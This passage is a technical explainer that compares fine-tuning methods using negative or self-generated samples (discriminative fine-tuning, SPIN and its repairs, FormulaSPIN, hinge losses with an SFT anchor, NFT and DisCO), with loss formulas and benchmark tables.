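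The prompt used to generate the negatives also makes a modest difference. DFT averaged 62.34 with negatives that the pretrained model wrote from the plain prompt, 62.44 with a chat template around the prompt, and 62.84 with the template and the "unhelpful assistant" message. Replacing that message with one asking for truthful answers gave 62.35. Guo and colleagues suggest that the unhelpful message produces more challenging negatives. This is surprising, since deliberately bad answers should be easier to recognise. The message may have changed the answers only slightly, because the pretrained Mistral-7B had never learned to obey system messages. DFT beat the SFT run by more than half a point even with the message asking for truthful answers.

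DFT's average score was 62.15 at sampling temperature 0, 62.37 at 0.3, 62.84 at 0.7 and 62.69 at 1.0. At temperature 0 the model always writes its most probable answer, so all the negatives for a prompt are identical and importance sampling no longer makes sense. DFT still scored above SFT at this temperature, which is another reason to doubt that its gain comes from estimating the sum over all texts.

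### How far to trust the gain

Guo and colleagues report no repeated runs and no error bars. The pages for the released models, including Hugging Face's *MetaMath-Mistral-7B-DFT* page, all list the same random seed, 42. Without repeated runs, nobody can tell how much of a one-point difference comes from the order of the data or other randomness in training. On IFEval, DFT's lead over SFT is eight of 541 prompts.

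The consistency of the results counts in DFT's favour. Apart from the main configuration and $\gamma = 1$, the tests above cover eleven variants of DFT, and all of them scored higher than SFT, by 0.68 points on average. This is probably a fairer estimate of the gain than the main configuration's 1.05, because that configuration has the best average in every test and Guo and colleagues mention no separate validation data for choosing it. But all eleven comparisons use the same SFT run, so an unusually poor run could make every variant look better than SFT.

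DFT and DFT2 also scored higher than SFT on two other models. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the average was 40.63 with SFT, 41.07 with DFT and 41.17 with DFT2. The gains were larger on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where the average rose from 67.56 with SFT to 69.44 with DFT and 69.42 with DFT2, and most of DFT's improvement was on ARC and TruthfulQA. But that model had already been through instruction training, and Guo and colleagues do not give its scores from before they trained it. SFT on UltraFeedback may have made it worse, in which case DFT could have scored higher because it did less damage rather than because it taught the model more.

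## Self-play fine-tuning and its repairs

Discriminative fine-tuning draws all its negatives from the pretrained model before training begins. Self-play fine-tuning draws new ones from the current model at the start of each round, so the negatives improve along with the model. In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) adapted the idea for language models from programs such as AlphaGo Zero, which mastered Go by playing against itself. Their method, SPIN, needs only demonstrations as training data. Like SFT, it trains the model to match those demonstrations, which limits what it can add. In later experiments, its scores fell after a few rounds.

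### One round of SPIN

SPIN starts from a model that has already been through SFT.

1. Freeze a copy of the current model, $\pi_t$, and sample one answer $y'$ from it for each prompt.

2. Pair each sample with the demonstration $y$ for the same prompt. The demonstration counts as the preferred answer and the sample as the rejected one, although nobody checks that the sample is worse.

3. Train on the pairs with the DPO loss, using the frozen copy as the reference model:

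$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPIN}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}\right)$$

4. Use the trained model as the new $\pi_t$ and start the next round.

Chen and colleagues describe this as a game. The model in training learns to tell demonstrations from its opponent's answers, and the opponent is meant to produce answers that pass for demonstrations. The best opponent that stays close to the old model is the newly trained model itself, so the opponent needs no separate training. They chose the logistic loss over a linear one because a linear loss has no lower bound, and training could therefore keep lowering the scores of the opponent's answers forever.

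### Why the process stops at the demonstrations

If the model already writes answers with the same probabilities as the demonstrators, then for any two answers A and B, the pair with A preferred occurs as often as the pair with B preferred. If training raises A's score above B's by $u$, the combined loss on the two pairs is $-\log\sigma(u) - \log\sigma(-u)$, which is smallest at $u = 0$. Any change raises the loss on one pair by more than it lowers the loss on the other, so the loss is lowest when the model stays the same.

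SFT has the same target, so SPIN can beat it only by making better use of limited data or limited model capacity. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed target caps performance. They call the demonstrations human, but OpenAI's Turbo models generated the dialogues in their dataset, UltraChat, so those models set the cap in their experiments.

Getting to the target is less certain than staying there. If each round minimises the loss perfectly, the next model is

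$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

where $p$ is the demonstrators' distribution. With $\beta = 1$, a single round reaches $p$. With a smaller $\beta$, the model overshoots. Take demonstrators who give answer A 60% of the time and B 40%, and a model that starts at 50% each:

| $\beta$ | Probability of A after one perfect round | After two |
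|---|---|---|
| 5 | 52% | 54% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 98% | Practically 0% |

Each round trained to its exact minimum multiplies the log-odds error by $1 - 1/\beta$, so such rounds converge only if $\beta$ exceeds one half. Chen and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ in the first three of their four rounds and $\beta = 5$ in the last. A low learning rate and two passes over the data presumably stop each round well short of the minimum. A moderate overshoot could take the model past the demonstrations, but only by exaggerating whatever distinguishes them from its own answers, including their style.

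### The original results

SPIN started from Zephyr-7B-SFT, a Mistral-7B model trained with SFT on 200,000 UltraChat dialogues, and reused 50,000 of the prompts. From the second round on, the training set also included the previous round's samples. The table shows three of the six benchmarks and the average of all six.

| Training | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
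| Starting model | 26.76 | 43.73 | 60.92 | 58.14 |
| One more epoch of SFT | 25.85 | 44.39 | 57.89 | 57.23 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 35.10 | 49.18 | 60.03 | 60.80 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 35.78 | 55.17 | 59.34 | 62.12 |
| SPIN, round 3 | 38.06 | 54.91 | 59.93 | 62.97 |
| SPIN, round 4 | 38.97 | 54.90 | 59.99 | 63.16 |
| DPO on 62,000 labelled pairs | 33.43 | 55.19 | 58.52 | 61.31 |

These results made self-play look very promising in 2024, because SPIN outscored DPO in its second round without any preference labels. Running DPO after the fourth round raised the average score to 64.05. GSM8K and TruthfulQA accounted for 78% of SPIN's total gain, while MMLU and WinoGrande scores fell slightly. The four rounds took about 36 hours on eight A100 GPUs, including six hours to generate samples.

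With more epochs on the first round's samples, the score levelled off below what the second round reached with fresh samples. Chen and colleagues read the shrinking gains in later rounds as a sign that the model was nearing its limit. But they also cut the learning rate to a fifth after the second round and raised $\beta$ fiftyfold for the last round, so part of the slowdown came from the settings.

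In one of their examples, the model learns the demonstration's opening better than the caution behind it. The prompt asks how economic growth in the English town of Horsham compares with that of its neighbours. The demonstration response disclaims access to current data and suggests consulting local statistics. After three rounds, the model also opens by disclaiming access to recent data, but it then cites a forecast of 2.3% annual growth from a report by the consultancy PwC.

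### What goes wrong in later rounds

SPIN did less well in two later papers that share a first author, *SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026). In both, SPIN ran for five rounds on 50,000 UltraChat demonstrations, and its average score peaked in the third round. The average then fell from 49.33 to 48.57 in the first paper and from 41.14 to 40.62 in the second. These drops are small and could be due to chance in single runs, but scores on individual benchmarks varied more. GSM8K accuracy in the *SPACE* experiment went from 38 to 33, 40, 35 and 35.

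Part of the problem is that SPIN's loss, like DPO's, can decrease while the demonstration becomes less probable. In the first round of the *SPACE* experiment, the demonstrations' log-ratios fell even as the gap between them and those of the model's own responses grew.

Both papers attribute the instability to a vanishing signal. If the sample is identical to the demonstration, the two log-ratios cancel, the loss is constant, and every model minimises it. But such a pair has no gradient, so it does not move the model. When two different answers are drawn from the same distribution, the loss is not constant, and the best model is the current one, as the argument about A and B shows.

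Noise is a more likely cause. The model equals its reference at the start of every round, so each pair of different answers gets the same weight, however small the difference in quality. As the samples become more like the demonstrations, more of the remaining differences are accidental, such as word choice. These accidental differences would cancel out over unlimited pairs, but with one sample for each of 50,000 prompts, the model can fit them.

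### The likelihood ratio as a discriminator

The main repair comes from treating the log-ratio between the model being trained, $\pi$, and the previous model, $\pi_t$, as the logit of a classifier. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) train a separate discriminator to tell generated images from real ones, but noise-contrastive estimation needs no second network because the model being trained also supplies the classifier. When the previous model generates the noise, with one sample per demonstration, the classifier gives an answer probability $\sigma(\log \pi/\pi_t)$ of being real. Training it to classify correctly pulls $\pi$ towards $p$, the distribution of real answers.

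Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Discriminative Optimization*, used this discriminator to fine-tune image models. They work out the average gradient of the loss, which in the notation used here is

$$\nabla \mathcal{L} = \sum_y \frac{\pi_t(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x) + \pi_t(y \mid x)}\,\big(\pi(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x)\big)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x).$$

Without the fraction, this would be the SFT gradient. The fraction starts at one half for every answer, then falls towards zero for answers that have gained probability since the round began and rises towards one for those that have lost it. On average, the method is therefore SFT with more weight on answers that training has made less likely. Any larger difference must come from using a finite set of samples.

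Fine-tuning cut FID, a distance between generated and real images for which lower is better, from 1.79 to 1.30 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.96 to 1.26 on large ImageNet images. Each round took less than 1% of the epochs used in pretraining. Zheng and colleagues argue that maximum-likelihood training makes a model of limited capacity cover too much of the data, which blurs its images, and that contrasting the data with the model's own samples sharpens them. They also cut the FID of VAR, a model that builds images from discrete tokens, from 1.92 to 1.73. FID measures how closely generated images match the data, which is also what the loss optimizes. Chat benchmarks test something less closely related to that match, so these results don't imply a similar gain for language models.

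Zheng and colleagues had to scale the log-ratio by a factor $\beta$, because the log-likelihood of an image can be in the thousands, where the sigmoid has almost no gradient. When $\beta$ is below 1, it causes the same overshoot as in SPIN. *Few-Step Diffusion Language Models via Trajectory Self-Distillation* (2026) applies the discriminator to language models that produce many tokens at once.

### SPACE: scoring each answer separately

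SPACE applies the same classification loss to language models, in self-play rounds. Write $r(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$ for an answer's log-ratio. With $K$ samples per demonstration, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPACE}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(y) - \log K\big) - \sum_{j=1}^{K} \log \sigma\big(\log K - r(y'_j)\big).$$

The main experiments use $K = 1$, which gives the loss of direct discriminative optimisation. The first step of a round is then the same as SPIN's, apart from the factor $\beta$, but the methods differ once the scores change. Suppose training has lowered the demonstration's log-probability by 2 and the sample's by 6. With $\beta = 1$, SPIN pushes the demonstration up and the sample down with a weight of only 0.018 each, because the gap between the two changes is already 4. SPACE pushes the demonstration up with a weight of 0.88 and the sample down with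 a weight of only 0.002. If the two answers are identical, SPACE's loss holds their probability at its value from the start of the round, while SPIN's has no effect on it.

Wang and colleagues started from the pretrained Mistral-7B, without SFT, and averaged ten benchmarks.

| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 48.42 | 48.51 | 47.82 | 49.33 | 48.61 | 48.57 |
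| SPACE | 48.42 | 50.18 | 51.48 | 51.83 | 52.03 | 52.43 |

SPACE raised the GSM8K score from 37.68 to 46.02 and the IFEval score from 23.63 to 35.90, and the demonstrations' log-ratios rose instead of falling. The setting put SPIN at a disadvantage, since it had also done poorly when started from an untuned model in the discriminative fine-tuning experiments. Self-play versions of two other gap-based losses, IPO and SimPO, barely improved on the starting model either.

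Wang and colleagues also prove that a model that matches the demonstrators will stay matched under SPACE. They present this as an advantage over SPIN, which has the same guarantee. The practical difference may come partly from how the log-ratios are scaled, as well as from SPACE's separate scoring. SPACE has no $\beta$, which amounts to fixing it at 1. Raising every token of a 300-token demonstration by 0.01 in log-probability brings its log-ratio to 3, and its gradient weight drops from 0.5 to 0.05. At SPIN's original $\beta$ of 0.1, the gap between the demonstration's log-ratio and the generated response's would have to reach 30 for the same drop. SPACE may therefore be steadier partly because each round changes the model less. SPIN with $\beta = 1$ would be a useful control.

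Using three samples per demonstration instead of one raised the average score after the first round from 50.18 to 51.25, but after the third round both averages were 51.83. On eight H100 processors, a round took 11.3 hours with three samples and 4 hours with one. Two one-sample rounds therefore took less time than one three-sample round, and they scored higher, at 51.48 compared with 51.25.

SPACE, trained for two rounds on up to 50,000 demonstrations, scored higher than SFT trained on 100,000 or 200,000. It also scored higher than SFT trained on the full 200,000 with every example duplicated. SFT's gains leveled off as the data grew.

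### T-SPIN: a third answer from the initial model

T-SPIN, the method of *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, keeps the gap and adds another one. Before the first round, the initial model writes an answer $y_0$ to every prompt, and these answers stay in the training set throughout. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{T-SPIN}} = \ell\big(\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y' \mid x)\big) + w\,\ell\big(\log \pi(y' \mid x) - \log \pi(y_0 \mid x)\big),$$

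with $\ell(u) = -\log\sigma(u)$. The first part ranks the demonstration above the latest sample, and the second ranks the latest sample above the initial model's answer. Wang and colleagues reason that the second gap still gives the model something to learn when the first has nearly closed. The weight $w$ is zero in the first round, where $y'$ and $y_0$ come from the same model, and 0.1 after that.

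T-SPIN also drops the reference model and scores answers by log-probability, which offsets the memory needed for the third answer. This change was meant to fix a mismatch in SPIN, where nearly half of the demonstrations in the second round had a higher log-ratio than the sample but a lower probability. The lower probability is not necessarily a problem, because even a model that matched its demonstrators perfectly would give a demonstration a lower probability than a fresh sample about half the time.

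Dropping the reference has a theoretical drawback, because it removes the correction that makes SPIN settle once its samples match the demonstrations. At that point, the first part of the loss without the reference is lowest for a model that makes all answers equally probable. The second part favours answers that have become more common since the start, which does not correct for this. The loss therefore does not make training stop at the demonstrations, so the number of rounds matters more.

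The experiments stopped well before any such collapse. Wang and colleagues started from Zephyr-7B-SFT, the model used in the original SPIN experiments, and averaged scores across ten benchmarks.

| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 38.56 | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 |
| T-SPIN without the third answer | 38.56 | 39.75 | 39.45 | 41.63 | 41.64 | 41.79 |
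| T-SPIN | 38.56 | 39.75 | 42.56 | 42.79 | 43.23 | 43.47 |

The middle row already avoids SPIN's late decline, so the change in scoring accounts for part of the improvement. Adding the third answer contributes another 1.7 points by the end. A version with the third answer and a reference model did worse than T-SPIN in every round.

With 50,000 demonstrations each, T-SPIN averaged 42.56 across ten benchmarks after two rounds, and SFT averaged 40.65 after two epochs. SFT on all 200,000 demonstrations averaged 42.01. T-SPIN's final average was 1.46 points higher than that, but about 80% of the difference comes from IFEval, where T-SPIN scored 31.08 and SFT 19.31. On the other nine benchmarks, T-SPIN averaged 44.8 and SFT 44.5. Without IFEval, SPIN's average is also barely higher than the starting model's, because losses on knowledge tests offset most of its gains in mathematics.

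The SFT runs also cast doubt on the original case for self-play. In 2024, another epoch of SFT on UltraChat had lowered Zephyr's GSM8K accuracy by a point. In the T-SPIN experiments, SFT on the same dataset raised GSM8K accuracy from 25.85 to 42.25, higher than either self-play method. Plain SFT could evidently still gain from the data, and how much it gains depends heavily on how the training is run.

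### FormulaSPIN: when the negative gives the right result

SPIN assumes that the demonstration is better than the model's sample, which is often false when a task has short answers with several correct forms. *Formula SPIN* (Xie, 2026) studied models that turn plain-English requests into spreadsheet formulas. If the demonstration is SUM(A1:A5) and the model writes A1+A2+A3+A4+A5, SPIN penalizes a correct answer. In another example the demonstration may use addition and the sample SUM, so training favors the form it penalized before.

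FormulaSPIN runs every sampled formula on its table and weights the SPIN loss by the outcome.

| Sampled formula | Weight |
|---|---|
| Identical to the demonstration, or fails to run | 0 |
| Gives a different result | 1 |
| Different form, same result | At most 0.25, in proportion to how common such formulas are among the weighted samples |

Xie first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with SFT on a dataset of about 70,000 requests, then ran four rounds of self-play. Exact match requires the same formula as the demonstration, while execution accuracy requires only the same result. The small penalty in the last row nudges the model towards the demonstrations' more concise style.

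| Training | Exact match | Execution accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 68.2 | 81.1 |
| SFT, three more epochs | 68.8 | 79.2 |
| SPIN | 70.6 | 82.4 |
| DPO with preferences from execution and GPT-4.1 | 72.2 | 84.5 |
| FormulaSPIN, weight 0 for equivalent formulas | 70.1 | 86.9 |
| FormulaSPIN, weight fixed at 0.10 | 72.3 | 85.4 |
| FormulaSPIN, adaptive weight | 74.9 | 87.1 |

Ordinary SPIN peaked at 71.9% exact match in the second round and then declined. The reported make-up of the samples helps explain why. In the first round, 71.4% were identical to the demonstration, 12.5% gave the same result in a different form, and 4.6% failed to run. Identical pairs have no effect on SPIN's loss, so in 44% of the pairs that did have an effect, SPIN trained the model against a correct formula. By the fourth round, that share had risen to 51%.

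Leaving out the equivalent formulas and the ones that failed to run raised execution accuracy from 82.4% to 86.9%, nearly the full method's score. Users who care only about the result gain almost nothing from the adaptive penalty, which mainly helps the model match the demonstrations' wording. Xie presents the method as self-improvement without additional data, but running the formulas shows which samples are wrong, and neither the demonstrations nor the samples contain that information.

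The evidence for the adaptive weight is weaker. The reported sample rates imply that the weight stayed between 0.129 and 0.138 in all four rounds, so it was almost constant, and it is hard to see why it should beat a fixed weight of 0.10 by 2.6 points of exact match. The paper also gives two scores for FormulaSPIN's first round, 70.1% and 68.5%. The gain over SFT is better supported, since Xie averaged the main results over three runs and found gains of 5.0 to 8.4 points in exact match on five base models.

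## Training on answers that a checker has marked

FormulaSPIN's largest gain came from checking each sampled formula, and many other tasks allow a similar check. Tests can check a program, a script can compare a final number with the reference, and a reward model can grade an essay. The simplest way to use the marks is to sample several answers per prompt, discard the failures and run SFT on the successes. *NFT* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) calls this rejection fine-tuning. It is the fair baseline for a contrastive method, which trains on the failures too.

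### What SFT on successes already achieves

Let $\pi_0$ be the model that wrote the answers, $Q(y)$ the probability that answer $y$ passes the check, and $V_0$ the model's overall pass rate on the prompt. By Bayes' rule, the successes follow the distribution

$$\pi_+(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,Q(y)}{V_0}.$$

SFT on the successes converges to $\pi_+$, given unlimited samples and a model that can represent $\pi_+$. If the checker always gives the same verdict on the same answer, $Q$ is 0 or 1 and $\pi_+$ contains no failures. If the verdict varies, $\pi_+$ still contains weak answers, but fewer than $\pi_0$.

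Discarding the failures loses less information than it seems to. The gradients of a model's log-probability on its own fresh samples average to zero, which is why unfiltered negatives add so little to DPO. Splitting that average by verdict, with $\pi_-$ for the distribution of failures, gives

$$V_0\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_+}\big[\nabla \log \pi(y)\big] = -(1-V_0)\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_-}\big[\nabla \log \pi(y)\big].$$

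On average, then, raising the probability of the successes and lowering the probability of the failures give the same first step. Using the failures can still make that step less noisy. If seven of eight answers pass, SFT on the successes adds up seven gradients that mostly cancel, and ignores the one failure. A method that uses the failures can also change how much weight each question gets, or move the model past $\pi_+$ without sampling again.

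### A hinge loss with an SFT anchor

Sarangi and Sinha (2026), in *Learning from Failures*, work out when a contrastive term takes the model past $\pi_+$ in the right direction. They draw a success $y_+$ and a failure $y_-$ independently and minimise a hinge loss with margin $m$ plus an SFT anchor with weight $\lambda$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\; m - s(y_+) + s(y_-)\big)\big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(y_+)\big]$$

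The score $s(y)$ is the log-probability $\log \pi(y)$ in one version and the log-ratio to the starting model, $\log \pi(y) - \log \pi_0(y)$, in the other.

A prompt with only two possible answers, A and B, shows how the loss behaves. Suppose A passes 80% of the time and B 40%, perhaps because the judges are users who disagree. The starting model writes A 60% of the time, so 64% of its answers pass. A makes up three quarters of the answers that pass and a third of those that fail. The table gives the exact minimum of each loss.

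| Training | Probability of A | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.600 | 0.640 |
| SFT on successes | 0.750 | 0.700 |
| Hinge and anchor, $m = 2$, $\lambda = 4$, either score | 0.854 | 0.742 |
| Hinge and anchor, $m = 0.1$, $\lambda = 4$, either score | 0.729 | 0.692 |
| Hinge alone, $m = 0.1$, log-probability | 0.525 | 0.610 |
| Hinge alone, $m = 0.1$, log-ratio | 0.624 | 0.649 |

With the small margin, contrastive training does harm because some of the pairs are misleading. A passed and B failed in half of all pairs, and B passed and A failed in one pair out of twelve. The remaining pairs contain the same answer twice and have no effect. The correct pairs stop raising A's score once it exceeds B's by the margin. Near the SFT solution, only the misleading pairs are still active, and they keep lowering A's score. A larger margin keeps the correct pairs active, and they outnumber the misleading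 ones six to one.

Sarangi and Sinha prove that a large enough margin and anchor weight always make the combination at least as good as SFT on the successes in one-step problems, where the model makes a single choice and then receives a mark. It is strictly better unless all the answers that can pass are equally likely to do so. If every answer has some chance of passing, their solution simplifies to

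$$\pi(y) - \pi_0(y) = \Big(1 + \frac{1}{\lambda(1-V_0)}\Big)\big(\pi_+(y) - \pi_0(y)\big).$$

The combination moves in exactly the same direction as SFT on the successes but goes further, 1.69 times as far in the example. The anchor must be strong enough that no probability becomes negative, which here requires $\lambda$ above 1.67. As $\lambda$ grows, the extra distance shrinks toward zero. Sarangi and Sinha describe the result as SFT with a wider trust region, meaning a larger limit on how far the model may move from where it started.

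Running SFT on successes a second time also goes further. In the example, sampling again from the model that SFT produced and training on the new successes would raise the probability of A to 0.857, almost the same as the 0.854 from the combination. Using the failures here saves a round of sampling, but it doesn't raise the probability of A beyond what a second round of SFT could reach.

### With and without a reference model

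At its ideal minimum, the version with a reference model is guaranteed to be no worse than the starting model, whatever the margin and the anchor weight. The version without one has no such guarantee. With the reference, scores start at zero, so the lead that A already has doesn't count towards the margin. Without it, the hinge term reaches zero once A leads by $m$, and if the starting model's lead is larger, training reduces it. This is why the pass rate in the table falls to 61%. With two answers, however, the reference version does worse than SFT on the successes whenever the margin is below $\ln(Q_A/Q_B)$, which is 0.69 in the example.

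The starting model determines which version does better at the same settings. If it already gives better answers more probability, the reference helps, because it preserves that ordering and adds to it. If it gives worse answers more probability, the reference preserves a bad ordering, and the plain version does better. Sarangi and Sinha compared the two versions in simulations with 32 possible actions, at 160 combinations of settings. The predicted version did better in 140 of them and tied in the other 20.

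### Reliable checkers and multi-step tasks

The improvement over SFT disappears if each complete answer either always passes the check or always fails it. The successes then contain only answers that always pass, so a model that matches them perfectly also passes every time. Adding contrast cannot improve on that optimum, for any margin and any positive anchor weight. Sarangi and Sinha put mathematics in this category. If training on failures helps in mathematics, the reason must therefore be a shortage of samples, limited model capacity or incomplete optimisation. A checker can also consistently accept wrong answers, in which case the ideal model passes every time but is not always right.

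Tasks with several steps pose a different problem, because the value of an early choice depends on what the model does later. Suppose the starting model picks one of two routes at random. The first succeeds 90% of the time. The second leads to another decision, which the model gets right only 10% of the time. SFT on the successes trains the model to get that decision right every time, because every successful attempt on that route did. This makes the second route better than the first. But the contrastive term steers the model away from it, because the marked samples come from the starting model, which usually failed on that route. After SFT alone, the model takes the second route 10% of the time and succeeds in 91% of attempts. After the combination, with a large margin and $\lambda = 10$, it takes that route 2% of the time and succeeds in 90.2%.

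In this simplified version, a small margin would help. In the full counterexample, which adds another starting point, the combination does worse than SFT on the successes at every margin and every finite anchor weight. The gap is small, but it rules out a general guarantee for agents that act in several steps, or for written solutions if the training treats each step as a separate decision.

### Retrieval and chat experiments

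Sarangi and Sinha tested the theory on document search, where success is a matter of degree. BART-large, a small text-generation model, writes short phrases that each identify one or more of the 8.8 million passages in the MS MARCO collection. The researchers took three checkpoints from its supervised training: early (1,000 updates), middle (3,000 updates) and final. A second model graded the identified passages' relevance to the query from 0 to 1, and this grade served as $Q$. For each training query, the researchers drew eight successes and eight failures. The table shows the average grade of phrases sampled from the trained models, over three random seeds.

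| Training | From early checkpoint | From middle checkpoint | From final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.530 | 0.576 | 0.631 |
| SFT on successes | 0.647 | 0.670 | 0.695 |
| Hinge and anchor, log-probability | 0.683 | 0.702 | 0.720 |
| Hinge and anchor, log-ratio | 0.684 | 0.706 | 0.723 |

Contrast adds between 0.025 and 0.037, about 30% to 43% of what SFT on the successes had already added. The standard errors are near 0.001, so the difference is not chance. The hinge losses had a wider search, over 45 combinations of margin and anchor weight, while the SFT runs varied only the learning rate. But the settings were chosen on 500 queries separate from the 6,980 used for the test, so selection alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large. The experiment does not compare contrast with a second round of SFT on fresh successes, as the two-answer example calls for.

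The reference version had a larger advantage on the model's 100 highest-scoring phrases, which search systems normally use, than on random samples. Starting from the early checkpoint, SFT on the successes slightly lowered the average grade of the top 100, from 0.394 to 0.386, even though it had improved the typical sample. The reference version raised the average to 0.470.

DPO did badly on the same marked pairs. With an SFT term, it averaged 0.527 when trained from the early checkpoint and 0.657 from the final one, well below SFT on the successes. This may be partly because the pairs lacked a margin, without which DPO has no theoretical guarantee of beating SFT. Plain DPO also lowered the early checkpoint's score from 0.530 to 0.490. At the ideal minimum of its loss, DPO should never do worse than the starting model, so real training can end far from the optimum in the theorems.

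In a chat experiment, Sarangi and Sinha sampled answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 8,000 UltraFeedback prompts. A reward model gave each answer a pass probability between 0.05 and 0.95, and a random draw then decided whether it passed. This deliberately added the noise that the theory requires. On held-out prompts, the starting model averaged 0.525, SFT on the successes 0.547, DPO 0.588, the hinge on log-probabilities 0.592 and the hinge on log-ratios 0.636.

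The best of these runs used no anchor. Adding one with a weight of 1 cut the score from 0.636 to 0.558, close to that of plain SFT. This is partly consistent with the formula, in which the extra distance shrinks as the anchor grows, but the theorem covers only strong anchors. In these runs, the anchor mainly protected against a badly chosen margin. At a margin ten times larger, the hinge without an anchor scored 0.509, below the starting model, and adding an anchor with a weight of 0.25 raised the score to 0.581.

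### Negative-aware fine-tuning

Three methods for reasoning models use failures in mathematics, where the checker is nearly deterministic. The method in *NFT*, negative-aware fine-tuning, stays closest to SFT. It starts from the fact that the old model's answers are a mixture of successes and failures:

$$V_0\,\pi_+(y) + (1-V_0)\,\pi_-(y) = \pi_0(y)$$

Since $\pi_0$ is known and the share of sampled answers that pass gives an estimate of $V_0$, any guess at $\pi_+$ implies a guess at $\pi_-$. Chen and colleagues let the model in training, $\pi$, stand for $\pi_+$. They fit it to the successes with the usual SFT loss, and fit the implied $\pi_-$ to the failures in the same way. With $R = \pi(y)/\pi_0(y)$, the loss on a failure is

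$$-\log \frac{1 - V_0 R}{1 - V_0}.$$

This gives each failure a downward push of $V_0 R/(1 - V_0 R)$ and each success an upward push of 1. If two of eight answers are right, each failure gets a push of 1/3 at the first step, so the six failures together balance the two successes. Once a failure is half as probable as it was at the start, its push drops to 0.14. The loss therefore has a floor and doesn't keep driving the probability of failures towards zero, unlike the log-sum-exp over negatives. If seven of eight answers are right, the one failure gets a push of 7 at the first step.

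The loss becomes infinite if a failed answer's probability rises by a factor of $1/V_0$, so the practical algorithm sets a lower limit on the fraction. It also applies the formula to each token separately, because the ratio for a whole long answer is too unstable. This is an approximation, since the formula uses the question's overall pass rate at every position, even though the chance of success falls sharply after a fatal mistake.

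Chen and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and model capacity, training on failures alone leads to the same $\pi_+$ as SFT on the successes. Failures can therefore help only by reducing the number of samples or the capacity the model needs. In experiments on Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, the method clearly beat rejection fine-tuning and matched or exceeded GRPO and DAPO, a refinement of GRPO. Chen and colleagues conclude that rejection fine-tuning had trailed reinforcement learning mostly because it discarded the failures.

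Negative-aware fine-tuning is an alternative to SFT when it is used once on a fixed pool of marked answers. The published algorithm samples a new pool from the updated model in every iteration, which effectively makes it reinforcement learning. GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, samples a group of answers to each question and weights each answer by its mark minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Negative-aware fine-tuning and GRPO have exactly the same gradient if the model makes only one update per batch and hard questions get a suitable extra weight. Rejection fine-tuning also effectively becomes reinforcement learning when it resamples, because its first step is, on average, the same as that of the simplest reinforcement learning algorithm, which raises the probability of each sampled answer in proportion to its reward.

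### DisCO and the weight on each question

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *DisCO*, start from GRPO and work back towards discriminative training. They show that with right-or-wrong marks, and leaving aside its penalty for drifting from a reference model, GRPO maximises

$$\sqrt{V_0(1-V_0)}\;\big(\text{average score of right answers} - \text{average score of wrong answers}\big),$$

where the scores are clipped probability ratios to the previous model. The bracket is a contrastive objective. The square root makes questions count less if the model nearly always or almost never gets them right. Li and colleagues call this difficulty bias and object that a single success in ten tries is a chance the model should learn from. When they removed the square root from GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, more questions reached a perfect pass rate and fewer stayed at zero.

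Each method in this area amounts to a different choice of that weight. The table below compares them at the first update on a batch with eight answers per question, ignoring differences in how they handle length. The SFT column follows from the gradient identity above.

| Right answers out of eight | SFT on successes | GRPO | DisCO | ConSPO (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.88 |
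| 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 7 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.50 |

SFT on the successes has the strongest difficulty bias of the four. Part of the apparent benefit of training on failures may therefore come from a better balance between questions, which SFT could also get by giving more weight to successes on hard questions.

DisCO drops the square root and the clipping. It scores an answer by either its average log-probability per token or the unclipped ratio of its token probabilities under the updated and previous models, averaged over tokens. In the basic version, the loss is the average score of the wrong answers minus the average score of the right ones. This loss can fall without limit, so DisCO also limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the updated model and the previous one. Another version handles questions with many more wrong answers than right ones.

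Li and colleagues report that DisCO achieves average gains of 7% over GRPO and 6% over DAPO on six mathematics benchmarks with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective*, the paper on ConSPO, reports a rerun of all three methods on the same model with the same limit of about 8,000 tokens per answer. DisCO scored 41.7 on that paper's seven benchmarks, compared with 40.0 for GRPO and 41.2 for DAPO. Researchers with a rival method have less reason to tune DisCO well, but the smaller lead suggests that much of the original gain depends on the setup.

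Tianbao Yang is the senior researcher on both DisCO and discriminative fine-tuning. Li and colleagues note that DisCO uses reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, while discriminative fine-tuning does not. DisCO's training also started from models that had already been through SFT on the worked reasoning of the larger DeepSeek-R1. DisCO is an alternative to GRPO for the stage after SFT.

### ConSPO

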